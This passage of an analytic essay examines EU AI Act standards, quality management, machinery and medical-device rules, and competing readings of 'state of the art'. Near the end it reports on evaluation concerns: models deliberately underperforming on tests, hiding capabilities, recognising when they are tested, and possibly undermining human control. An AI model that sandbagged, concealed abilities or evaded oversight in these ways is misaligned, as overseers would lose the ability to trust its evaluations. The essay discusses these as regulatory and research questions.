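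Defenders of the Act can therefore take a moderate position. If developers of hiring software come to accept a better way of testing for bias, Article 8 makes that method relevant to every provider without an amendment to the law. A method from last month's research paper would not usually qualify. But the definition of "state of the art" is an instruction to the standards bodies, and a court could interpret Article 8 differently.

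### When a provider can assess its own system

Article 40 contains the presumption of conformity, which has the same limits as in other product laws. Under Article 43, how standards affect the route to market depends on the kind of system.

For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, providers assess their own systems whether or not they follow a standard. Following one only makes it easier to show that the system complies. Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance, are subject to a rule similar to the one for radio equipment. Their providers can choose self-assessment only if they have applied cited standards or common specifications, and otherwise need a notified body.

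AI systems in regulated products go through the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and the assessor checks the AI requirements at the same time. Some of those laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by a notified body by applying cited standards. To use that option for a product with a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer must also apply cited standards or common specifications that cover the AI Act's requirements. The European Parliament and Council clarified in the 2026 amendment that including such a system does not automatically require an outside assessment.

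Makers of lifts and facial-recognition systems have a strong reason to want AI standards, because those standards can save them the cost of a notified body. Makers of hiring software have less reason to want them, because they can sell their products without following any standard, though they must then justify every choice themselves if an authority asks.

### The work of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The European Commission based its first standardisation request on its proposal for the AI Act, so it issued a new one in June 2025 to match the final law. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, 17 partner and liaison organisations can also comment on drafts, including the European Trade Union Confederation and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies. Their involvement matters more than it would for lift standards,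 because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, and engineers have no special expertise in discrimination. The Commission also told CEN and CENELEC to bring in experts on fundamental rights and data protection.

The Commission sends officials to the committee's meetings as "European Counsellors". They can point out where a text departs from the law, but they do not draft it. The standards bodies also have to report to the Commission every three months. Looking for problems earlier makes sense after EN 18031, the cybersecurity standard whose weaknesses the Commission dealt with by restricting its citation.

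The European Commission generally prefers to adopt international standards, but the AI Act has made this difficult. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI within an organisation, was already available. The Commission explains in its FAQ that it asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires.

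The request also allows for differences between AI systems as unlike as a credit-scoring program and a surgical robot. The standards may include specifications for particular sectors. Where they do not cover a particular purpose, they must at least offer a range of technical solutions for the provider to choose from. They must also contain test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. Such criteria would help a firm that departs from a standard by giving it something definite to match, as the lift maker Orona had. If a standard only offers options, the provider has to defend its choice.

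The Commission gave more specific instructions for accuracy. It defined accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and warned against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which is only one way to measure performance. Providers will have to select suitable measures, declare the results and show that they are reliable. Where justified, the standards should set out measures for particular kinds of system.

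CEN and CENELEC published their first standard under the Act, on quality management, in July 2026. They had not yet published those on the other nine subjects. JTC 21 is also preparing supporting documents. CYS, the Cypriot standards body, listed a draft classification of computer-vision tasks, prEN 18288, as open for comment until 6 July 2026. *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, from the German standards body DIN, describes a planned guide to how the standards fit together. The guide will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity.

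### EN 18286, the first cited standard

The Commission cited the quality management standard, EN 18286:2026, on 14 October 2026 in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The standard sets requirements for how organisations that provide AI systems in any sector define, implement and maintain their quality management systems.

Article 17 of the Act lists what a quality management system must include. The provider needs a strategy for complying with the law and handling changes to its product, and written procedures for design, testing and data management. It must plan how to monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents, and set out the responsibilities of managers and staff. It must also record which standards it applies and how it will meet any requirement they do not cover. A provider can scale these measures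 to its size, as long as the level of protection does not fall.

A comparison by BSI (2026) shows why firms could not simply use the standards they already had. Neither ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, nor ISO/IEC 42001 covers reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 does include controls on data, but firms can choose which controls to apply. ISO 9001 also differs from the AI Act in purpose. ISO 9000, which supplies its vocabulary, defines quality largely by customers' requirements. The customer for hiring software is the employer, but the AI Act is mainly meant to protect the applicants, who did not choose the software.

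Many of the claims for EN 18286 come from organisations with a stake in it. CEN-CENELEC, whose national members sell the standard, wrote that it "changes everything". In July, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) credited it with "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", almost three months before the Commission cited the standard. Even now, the presumption applies only to the parts of the Act that the standard covers.

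Support from ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, is more telling because ANEC does not sell standards. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC's experts contributed from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements on consumer protection and accountability. It also argues that the standard gives consumers stronger safeguards by turning legal duties into processes that an outsider can verify. However, ANEC helped write the standard, so its support is not neutral.

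Article 40 may not give a presumption of conformity with Article 17. As enacted in 2024, Article 40 applies the presumption to the requirements for the system and to certain duties for general-purpose models. Article 17 places a duty on providers and is in a different section of the Act. Even the European Commission described the presumption in its request as covering Articles 9 to 15. Read literally, Article 40 would give a provider that follows EN 18286 no presumption of conformity with Article 17, the article the standard was written to support.

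The Commission is very unlikely to have intended that, since it asked for a standard on Article 17 and then cited that standard. A recital in the 2026 amendment also favours the wider reading, because it refers to cited standards that give a presumption of conformity with the Act's "requirements or obligations". Providers can reasonably act on that reading, but they should keep enough evidence to show they meet Article 17 without the presumption. They should also check the standard's Annex Z and the decision citing the standard for any restrictions.

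### A maker of hiring software

Suppose a firm with 40 employees sells software that scores job applications, and employers interview the highest-scoring applicants. The software is high-risk because it is used in hiring, and the firm may assess it without a notified body. The firm has to check that its quality management system meets Article 17 and that its technical documentation shows that the software meets the applicable requirements. It must also check that its design process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation.

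EN 18286 helps mainly with quality management. To follow it, a firm writes a procedure for approving training data and names the person responsible. The firm also decides which tests each new version must pass before release, and who will inform the authorities if something goes seriously wrong. If an authority later questions these arrangements, the firm can cite the standard, and on the wider reading of Article 40 the authority has to show what is wrong with them.

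The firm's position on the other requirements is weaker:

| Requirement | What EN 18286 gives the firm | What the firm still has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | A presumption of conformity, on the wider reading | That it applies the standard in practice |
| Risk management (Article 9) | A place for this work in its procedures | That it found the important risks, such as low scores for people with career breaks, and dealt with them |
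| Data (Article 10) | Procedures for managing data | That the past applications it used are representative enough, and that it looked for bias and corrected it |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | A presumption only for any parts listed in Annex Z | That the rest is complete |
| Logs and information (Articles 12 and 13) | Procedures for keeping records | That the software logs the right events and employers can interpret its scores |
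| Human oversight (Article 14) | Clear responsibilities within the firm | That recruiters can question and override a score |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Procedures for testing | That the scores are accurate enough for hiring, and that applicants cannot easily manipulate them |

Suppose the firm trained the software on ten years of decisions by companies that mostly hired men. The firm's procedures require a test of how often the software agrees with past recruiters, and it passes with 95%. The records are all in order, but the software still favours men. An authority could act under Article 10 because the data are biased, without finding fault with the firm's quality management. The 95% would also be a weak defence under Article 15, because it measures how well the software imitates past recruiters, whereas employers bought it to find suitable candidates.

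A defender of the Act could fairly reply that the quality management system still helps. Its records show what data the firm used, who approved it and which test failed to detect the problem, so the authority can trace the error and the firm can correct it in every copy it has sold. Without these records, a rejected applicant might never learn that the software was at fault. The standards on data and accuracy are also meant to cover what EN 18286 leaves out, once the Commission cites them.

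Until then, the firm has to assemble its own evidence for those requirements, perhaps from international standards, published research on bias in hiring or tests by an outside laboratory. With 40 employees, it may qualify for the simplified form of quality management, which would save it some work. But if it applies only part of EN 18286, it can claim the presumption of conformity only for that part.

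## The case for putting AI rules into each product's own law

Before the AI Act, no product law covered software that ranks job applicants, but machinery law applied to robot arms long before anyone fitted them with cameras and neural networks. Inspectors and notified bodies already know how these machines hurt people. Much of the machinery and medical-device industry therefore wants the same people to assess a product's AI under the same law as the rest of the product.

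### The industry's argument

The German medical technology association BVMed points out that medical device law already requires safety, performance, outside assessment and monitoring after sale. It wants any further AI duties "legally integrated into" that framework. DIHK (2026), the umbrella body of Germany's chambers of commerce, also complains that the AI Act creates overlapping rules for medical software.

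The argument is strongest for deciding how accurate an AI system must be. Doctors might welcome a program that misses one tumour in 50 if radiologists miss more. The same miss rate would be unacceptable in a camera that protects workers from a robot arm, because if they approached the arm 100 times a day, the camera would miss them about twice a day. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy in both cases, and only someone who knows the product can turn that into a number.

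The complaint about duplicated assessments is weaker, because Article 43(3) of the AI Act already provides for a single assessment of most regulated products. Manufacturers still have to reconcile two sets of definitions, duties and standards, which can be expensive for a small firm.

### Sections A and B of Annex I

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Article 6(1) test for whether AI in a product is high-risk is the same for both sections, but the consequences are very different.

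Section A lists the laws on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices, among others. Makers of these products must comply with both the AI Act and the product's own law. Section B originally listed the laws on vehicles, aircraft, trains and marine equipment. Under Article 2(2), hardly any of the AI Act applies directly to these products. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules under the sector's own law. Until it does, manufacturers have no equivalent AI duties unless the sector's law already contains them.

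### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council moved machinery from Section A to Section B in Regulation 2026/1744. Recital 42 cites possible overlaps between the AI Act and machinery law, and the "specific nature" of the sector. Yet recital 37 describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", because it deals with risks such as bias and unpredictable model behaviour. The legislators thus accepted the industry's argument for machinery but rejected much of it for other products.

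Machinery makers will still face AI requirements, because a new paragraph in Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation obliges the Commission to add them to that Regulation by delegated act. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's requirements for the AI system itself and its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own rules for regulated products take effect. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) describes the change as affecting how authorities assess AI-enabled machinery, with no immediate new obligations for all machinery.

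Until the Commission cites AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, Article 20(10) of that Regulation lets manufacturers follow those cited under the AI Act and be presumed to conform with the AI requirements in machinery law. Both routes may therefore depend on the same standards for some time.

The legislators also narrowed the definition of "safety component". Under the revised Article 3(14) of the AI Act, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, performance optimisation, quality control and similar functions. According to recital 7, the provider determines the intended purpose, which might seem to let firms avoid the rules by describing their products carefully.

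Article 6(1b) limits that risk, because AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose. A program that plans a robot's movements to save time could qualify if an error would make the arm hit a worker. The narrower term does not affect software that is itself a medical device, such as a program that looks for tumours, because Article 6(1) covers whole products as well as components.

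Under Article 6(1c), the AI in a product is no longer high-risk just because the product needs an outside assessment for reasons unrelated to health and safety. For example, a radio maker may need a notified body only because it has not applied cited standards on the use of spectrum.

For products that stay in Section A, the legislators chose a compromise. Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit AI Act duties that a product's own law already matches, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt the necessary delegated acts by 2 August 2027, and each must specify the systems and duties concerned. This could remove duplication without exempting a whole sector, but it requires comparing the laws duty by duty. A general rule on product safety, for instance, is hard to equate with a duty to examine training data for bias.

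According to recital 21, the joint standards that the Commission must request under Article 40(2) should build on standards already cited under each law, so work on the joint standards can make little progress until more AI standards exist. Article 96(1)(g) requires guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to fit AI duties into a firm's existing risk and quality management.

### Self-evolving machines

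The Machinery Regulation of 2023 was a good candidate for this approach because it already dealt with machine learning. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards that could arise after sale as a system's "self-evolving behaviour" develops. Such a system must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must record data on its safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand.

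The Regulation's Annex I, which is unrelated to the AI Act's Annex I, lists machinery that needs stricter assessment. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Their manufacturers need a notified body even if they follow cited standards. Ordinary safety devices that detect people are in Part B, which lets manufacturers assess their own products if cited standards cover all the relevant requirements.

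The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover any system that acquired its behaviour through training, or only one that continues to learn in the factory. The references to later development favour the narrower reading. But a network that stopped learning before sale can still fail in ways its maker did not foresee, which is a good reason for an outside assessment. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a cautious manufacturer would involve a notified body.

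### Medical devices and the unfinished reform

The Medical Device Regulation has rules on software but none written for machine learning. In June 2025 the Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, published joint guidance (MDCG 2025-6) on how the regulation fits with the AI Act. Under the AI Act, AI in a medical device is generally high-risk only if a notified body has to assess the device. Tumour-detection software would normally qualify, while many of the simplest devices would not. High-risk status does not move a device into a higher risk class under device law.

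The guidance encourages manufacturers to combine the two sets of duties. They can keep one technical file and add AI procedures to their existing quality management system. If a device continues to learn after sale, changes that the manufacturer planned and documented in the first assessment do not require a new assessment under the AI Act. Manufacturers complained that the guidance mostly repeats the two laws and does not answer questions about product changes, clinical studies and safety components.

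The Commission proposed a more radical solution in December 2025, as part of its wider reform of device law. It would move both device regulations to Section B to make the rules leaner and more coherent, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Medical Device Network reports that Parliament backed the idea by a large majority on 26 March 2026. One commentator it quoted welcomed the idea but expected a "disorderly transition" before manufacturers saw any benefit.

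In negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, Parliament and the Council agreed on 7 May to keep devices in Section A. The reform of device law is a separate proposal, however, and Parliament continued to work on it, so the law firm Gleiss Lutz was premature in concluding that the exemption would not go ahead.

Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. Certifiers immediately criticised exemptions from the AI Act, which suggests that the committee kept at least part of the plan to move medical devices out of Section A. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on a final text, so the devices remain in Section A.

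The Commission's proposal for devices would impose a weaker duty than the one legislators adopted for machinery:

| Products | Section of Annex I | How AI requirements reach manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| Toys, lifts, radio equipment and, at present, medical devices | A | The AI Act applies directly |
| Vehicles, aircraft, trains and marine equipment | B | The Commission must take the AI Act into account when it adopts rules under the sector's law |
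| Machinery | B | The Commission must add requirements that reflect the AI Act, to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Medical devices, as proposed in December 2025 | B | The Commission would have to take the AI Act into account when it adopts rules under device law |

Under the proposal, the Commission could take the AI Act into account and still decide that device law needs few additions. Gleiss Lutz notes that notified bodies assessing high-risk AI in devices would still have to meet certain AI Act requirements. Patients would therefore keep some assurance about the assessor but have less certainty about what it must check.

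### The case for one law

Supporters of a single law reply that many AI failures have little to do with the type of product. A network that fails to recognise people in poor light is dangerous in a robot, a lift door or a hospital bed. If each sector writes its own rules, one may require tests for this failure years before another, even if all three manufacturers bought the software from the same supplier. Consumers and patients cannot be expected to know which law covers the AI in a product, so they have an interest in the same protection everywhere.

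Sector regulators may also overlook harms outside their usual field. Machinery inspectors know about injuries such as crushed hands, but they have had little reason to look for discrimination, which the AI Act's data rules are partly meant to prevent.

The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies, warned in its September 2026 *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* that the reform of device law could become a "sector exit" from the AI Act. After the committee vote in December, it added that exemptions from the Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, so it is unsurprising that it opposes reducing them. Its concern about the AI Act is harder to dismiss as self-interest, because many devices would need a notified body under either section.

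### A camera that stops a robot arm

A useful example for comparing the two routes is a robot arm that works without a fence in a packing plant. A camera monitors the floor, and a neural network that no longer learns stops the arm when a person approaches. This detection system is clearly a safety component, since its purpose is to prevent injuries.

A machinery assessor would start with how far away a person must be for the arm to stop safely. If the system takes 0.1 seconds to recognise a person and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop, someone walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres before it stops. The camera must therefore react when the person is at least that far outside the arm's reach, plus a margin for error. The assessor would also ask what happens if dust covers the lens or the camera loses power.

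The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards until new ones arrive. It says that to limit their liability, manufacturers must also consider the state of science and technology, which can go further than accepted practice.

If machinery had stayed in Section A, all these checks would still apply, and from August 2028 the manufacturer would also have to meet the AI Act's requirements directly. It would have to check whether the training images included people who crouch, use wheelchairs or carry boxes that hide their bodies (Article 10), and tell the plant about conditions in which the camera is less reliable (Article 13). The notified body would need a designation under the AI Act that covers systems processing images and video, one of the categories in the new Annex XIV. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026),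 published by a French occupational-risk body, instead describes the Machinery Regulation as the primary framework for AI with a safety function in machines.

The Commission's delegated act should bring most of the AI Act's checks into machinery law by the same date. But Article 8 refers to "relevant" requirements and to "health and safety requirements", so the delegated act could leave some checks out. Suppose the network often mistakes a wheelchair for a person standing much closer, and so stops the arm whenever a worker who uses a wheelchair enters the room. Nobody gets hurt, so a machinery assessor might treat the stops as only a nuisance. But the worker could lose the job because production keeps stopping, and Article 10 of the AI Act is meant to make providers look for this kind of bias.

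Employers' duties under Article 26 of the AI Act could also disappear. The article requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but it no longer applies to machinery, and the Commission is not obliged to copy it into machinery law. Workplace-safety law partly fills this gap by requiring employers to inform workers about dangerous equipment.

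The AI Act route has a different weakness. Its general requirements might lead a manufacturer to test the network separately from the machine. For example, a software update could raise the share of people the camera recognises from 99% to 99.9% but make recognition 0.2 seconds slower. The new version would do better on an accuracy test, but a person could walk another 32 centimetres towards the arm before it stops. Machinery law still applies under Section A, so the manufacturer should catch the problem, but only if whoever approves the update also remeasures the stopping distance.

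## The case for a stricter test: state of the art as the frontier of knowledge

Whichever law covers an AI system, its maker needs to know how good the safeguards have to be. For medical devices, the usual answer is accepted good practice. Professions build this up partly by learning from failures, such as implants that break or machines that cost operators their fingers. That way of learning is too dangerous for products that could kill thousands of people in a single failure, so supporters of a stricter test want authorities to judge those products by the most advanced knowledge available, even if few firms act on it yet.

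### The Kalkar reactor and the German scale

German law on dangerous technology has used such a test for decades. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first construction permit for a nuclear plant at Kalkar, a fast breeder reactor, which produces plutonium while it runs. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the operator had to take "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued, and a court in North Rhine-Westphalia doubted that parliament could leave so much to such general words.

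The German Constitutional Court, in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), upheld the Act. It compared three phrases that legislators can use to keep safety law up to date, each of which has a rough counterpart in EU law:

| German phrase | What authorities have to establish | Closest EU counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | What most practising engineers think | "State of the art" as usually read for medical devices |
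| State of the art | Which techniques are most advanced, even without general recognition or practical confirmation | The Commission's guidance on machinery, which adds a limit on cost |
| State of science and technology | What current science shows to be necessary | The liability defence for defects that nobody could have discovered |

The words "state of the art" are therefore a poor guide to how strict a rule is. In medical-device law they usually mean something close to the most lenient of the German phrases.

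The Court noted that majority opinion among engineers is the easiest to establish but lags behind technology. Authorities and judges find it harder to establish the facts under the stricter phrases. The Court accepted this difficulty, and some legal uncertainty, for the sake of what it called a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights", in which safety duties grow with knowledge. It thought rigid statutory limits would make people less safe.

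It also held that the more serious the possible harm, the lower the probability of an accident must be. The Court gave no formula, but suppose a society tolerates a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills one person. For an accident that kills 100,000, the same expected loss means a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million. No industry can demonstrate a figure that low by counting past accidents. Regulators have to rely on a scientific understanding of how the technology fails, which is a good reason for the law to refer to science.

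The Act did not require absolute certainty, and the Court left the executive to decide how much remaining risk to accept. But the Court added in its full judgment that if scientists consider a precaution necessary and engineers cannot yet build it, the authorities must refuse the licence. Under machinery law, by contrast, a manufacturer that cannot reach a safety goal only has to come as close as current techniques allow.

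Kalkar is a limited precedent for AI. The Court decided that parliament could choose this test, not that every dangerous technology needs it. In addition, nuclear regulators license a small number of plants one by one. Regulators could not do that for every program that ranks job applicants, though individual licensing is more realistic for the few most capable AI models.

### What a manufacturer could have known

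EU product-liability law already applies a frontier-of-knowledge test, but only after a product has caused harm. Under a 1985 directive, the producer of a defective product could escape liability by proving that "the state of scientific and technical knowledge" at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The British version of this defence referred instead to what a producer of similar products "might be expected" to have discovered. The Commission took the United Kingdom to court because this wording seemed to excuse a firm whose competitors were equally ignorant.

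In *Commission v United Kingdom* (Case C-300/95, 1997), the Court of Justice held that the defence refers to the most advanced knowledge, whatever the industry's practices and safety standards. The only limit was that the knowledge must have been accessible. The Advocate General's example was that a European producer could hardly be expected to know the findings of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal. The Court still dismissed the action, because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the law wrongly.

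Directive 2024/2853 replaces the old rules for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including AI. It keeps the defence, although member states may remove it under certain conditions. A manufacturer that still controls its product after sale, for example through updates, must also take into account what researchers discover while it has that control.

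Suppose a widely read paper shows that tumour-detection networks often fail on images from one brand of scanner, but no manufacturer tests for this yet. A firm that skips the test may still follow accepted practice. If its software then misses a patient's tumour because the image came from that brand of scanner, the firm cannot claim that nobody could have discovered the defect.

The development-risk defence in EU product liability law gives the stricter reading only partial support. The defence concerns what a firm could have known about its product, not which safeguards it should have used. Liability rules also determine who pays for harm, which a firm can insure against, whereas a strict test before sale could keep the product off the market.

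### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The AI Act comes closest to the stricter reading in its rules on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who drafted the detailed guidance assumed that these rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers.

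Article 55 requires those providers to evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act does not define "state of the art" here either, so the detail comes from the Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

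The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at a given time. Accepted good practice therefore meets the ISO definition of the state of the art but is one level below the Code's. The phrase now has two meanings under the AI Act, because the Commission told the bodies writing standards for high-risk systems that the state of the art need not include experimental research.

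The difference could matter a great deal in testing. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and its competitors test for this by giving their finished models a list of exam questions. A model trained to refuse such questions would pass, even if a determined attacker could get round the refusals. Under the Code, the developer must use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques to draw out what the model can do. The evaluators need adequate access, including, where appropriate, to a version with the fewest safeguards. They must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and must check that it is not deliberately underperforming. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most such evaluations.

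The Code's signatories recognise that they will "often" need at least the state of the art, but they may use a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the risk, or an alternative that is at least as safe and more efficient. This flexibility partly answers the objection from medicine that the newest techniques have the least evidence behind them. A firm must be able to justify its choice of method to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

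Signatories must also keep their overall safety plan, which the Code calls a framework, at least state-of-the-art. They must reassess it at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and sooner if something important changes. By contrast, the five-year review cycle for European standards could leave a method for testing AI models long out of date.

### No presumption of conformity

The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that gives providers one way to demonstrate compliance. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on it until a harmonised standard is available, but only the standard would give a presumption of conformity. According to the Code's objectives, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

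A signatory of the Code lacks the protection that GGP had in the lawnmower case, because the AI Office can find that a model breaches Article 55 without first rebutting a legal presumption in the provider's favour. A provider that rejects the Code must show that it complies by other adequate means. Meta's refusal to sign in July 2025 did not exempt its models from the Act.

So the strictest definition of the state of the art in EU product law is in a document that nobody has to sign. If a future harmonised standard for these models adopts the less strict ISO definition, a firm could gain more legal protection by meeting that standard than by following the document.

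The AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and may consider commitments under the Code when setting the amount. Four months later, no published decision shows whether the Office will hold signatories to the Code's definition.

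### The ban on nudification tools

In its 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the European Union banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December. It covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards in place.

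Under Recital 12, safeguards are adequate only if they "align with the state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. If users could defeat the best filters on the market by rewording a request, those filters would meet the first condition but probably not the second.

This gives some support to a stricter test, because the provider cannot defend itself merely by pointing to what others do. But the recital does not define "state-of-the-art" as the frontier of research, and its examples include familiar techniques such as content filters and training a model to refuse. The safeguards must also be reasonable for the particular system. The demand for results makes the test strict, and a provider would face that demand even if "state-of-the-art" only meant good practice.

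### When the best available methods are not good enough

A test based on the frontier of knowledge assumes that somebody already knows how to make the product safe, which is doubtful for the most capable AI models.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Part of the argument was that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could conceal. Anthropic listed several weaknesses in its case, including that models might recognise when they were being tested more often than it believed.

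Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

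The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. The review shows that one leading developer's evidence falls short, but leaves open whether anyone could produce better evidence. Cotra (2026), who also works at METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a test of its behaviour, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or only taught it to pass.

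A regulator that asked only whether a developer used the best available methods might therefore have to approve a model that nobody could show to be safe. Supporters of a strict test can reply that, under Kalkar, German authorities must refuse a licence if the necessary precautions do not yet exist. Similarly, the Code allows signatories to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must reduce the risks and assess them again. Signatories also accept the precautionary principle, under which gaps in the evidence are no reason to ignore a risk.

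The reply works in principle, but in practice a developer might have to hold back a useful model for years because of a danger that does not exist. Whether the delay is justified depends on how likely and how severe the danger is, which current methods cannot establish.

### A frontier that other firms cannot see

Firms can follow the most advanced practice only if they know what it is. Much of the relevant science in the nuclear industry and in medicine is published, but leading AI companies keep a good deal of their research secret.

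METR ran into this problem in November, when it reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, even for those who saw it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

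One answer comes from liability law, which counts only accessible knowledge. If the AI Office adopted that limit, it would not blame a developer for failing to use a rival's secret safeguard. This would be fair to the developer, but a firm could keep a good method secret, and the legal standard for other firms would not rise.

The AI Office is better placed than any competitor to notice that one developer uses a much better test than the others, because signatories must give it their frameworks without redactions. However, its duty of confidentiality would limit what it could tell the other developers. Cotra favours publishing far more of the evidence itself, so that companies can copy one another's methods and outside scientists can check the evaluators' judgement. Cotra thinks this must happen before the industry can agree on shared technical standards. Some redactions would still be necessary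 to protect trade secrets.

### Firms that set their own bar

Because there are only a handful of providers, the companies subject to the rules also strongly influence what the rules require. The Code's "best practice" is whatever those providers accept as best, so the standard could drop if several of them relaxed their policies together.

Mowshowitz (2026) describes a dispute over a change of this kind in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The campaigner Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for dropping, in a new safety policy, its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A test based on the forefront of research is less affected by such changes, because a published method still exists after a company stops promising to use it.

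But a strict test can also discourage firms from looking for better methods. A company that invents an expensive safeguard may create a new duty for itself, which it can avoid by not doing the research. Amodei's general defence of Anthropic suggests why a leading company might do the research anyway. He describes a "race to the top", in which one company shows that it can build the technology responsibly and so raises the standard for the whole industry. The law could strengthen that effect by making slower rivals adopt the safeguard, provided they can find out how it works.

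Independent evaluators are another check, and signatories must bring them in unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the firm cannot find anyone qualified. The Code requires evaluators to be financially independent and to reach their conclusions free from the firm's control. It is less clear whether a company may stop them from publishing those conclusions, as Anthropic could have done with METR's October review.

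The Code leaves the most important judgement, how much risk is acceptable, to the companies. In Kalkar, public authorities decided how much remaining risk people near the reactor would have to live with. Under the Code, each signatory writes its own criteria and must justify them to the AI Office, but the Code sets no maximum probability for any of the disasters it lists.

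## The case against leaving AI safety to standards bodies

Critics of the AI Act object to letting standards committees decide questions such as how much bias is tolerable or how closely people must supervise a machine. Few people mind when a similar committee of engineers decides how far a lawnmower's blade must be from its casing. Better procedure could meet some of the critics' complaints, such as those about secrecy and industry influence, but others would apply to any standards body, however well run.

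### Fairness has no neutral definition

Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, of the engineering school Télécom Paris, point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that the EU had never before used the CE mark to show respect for fundamental rights. Their main example of why this is difficult is fairness, which has several mathematical definitions that often cannot all hold at once. They cite COMPAS, American software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, which was unfair to African Americans by one measure and fair by another.

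Suppose a similar program assesses 100 people in each of two groups:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who go on to reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the program flags as dangerous | 40 | 16 |
| Flags that prove correct | 30 of 40 (75%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
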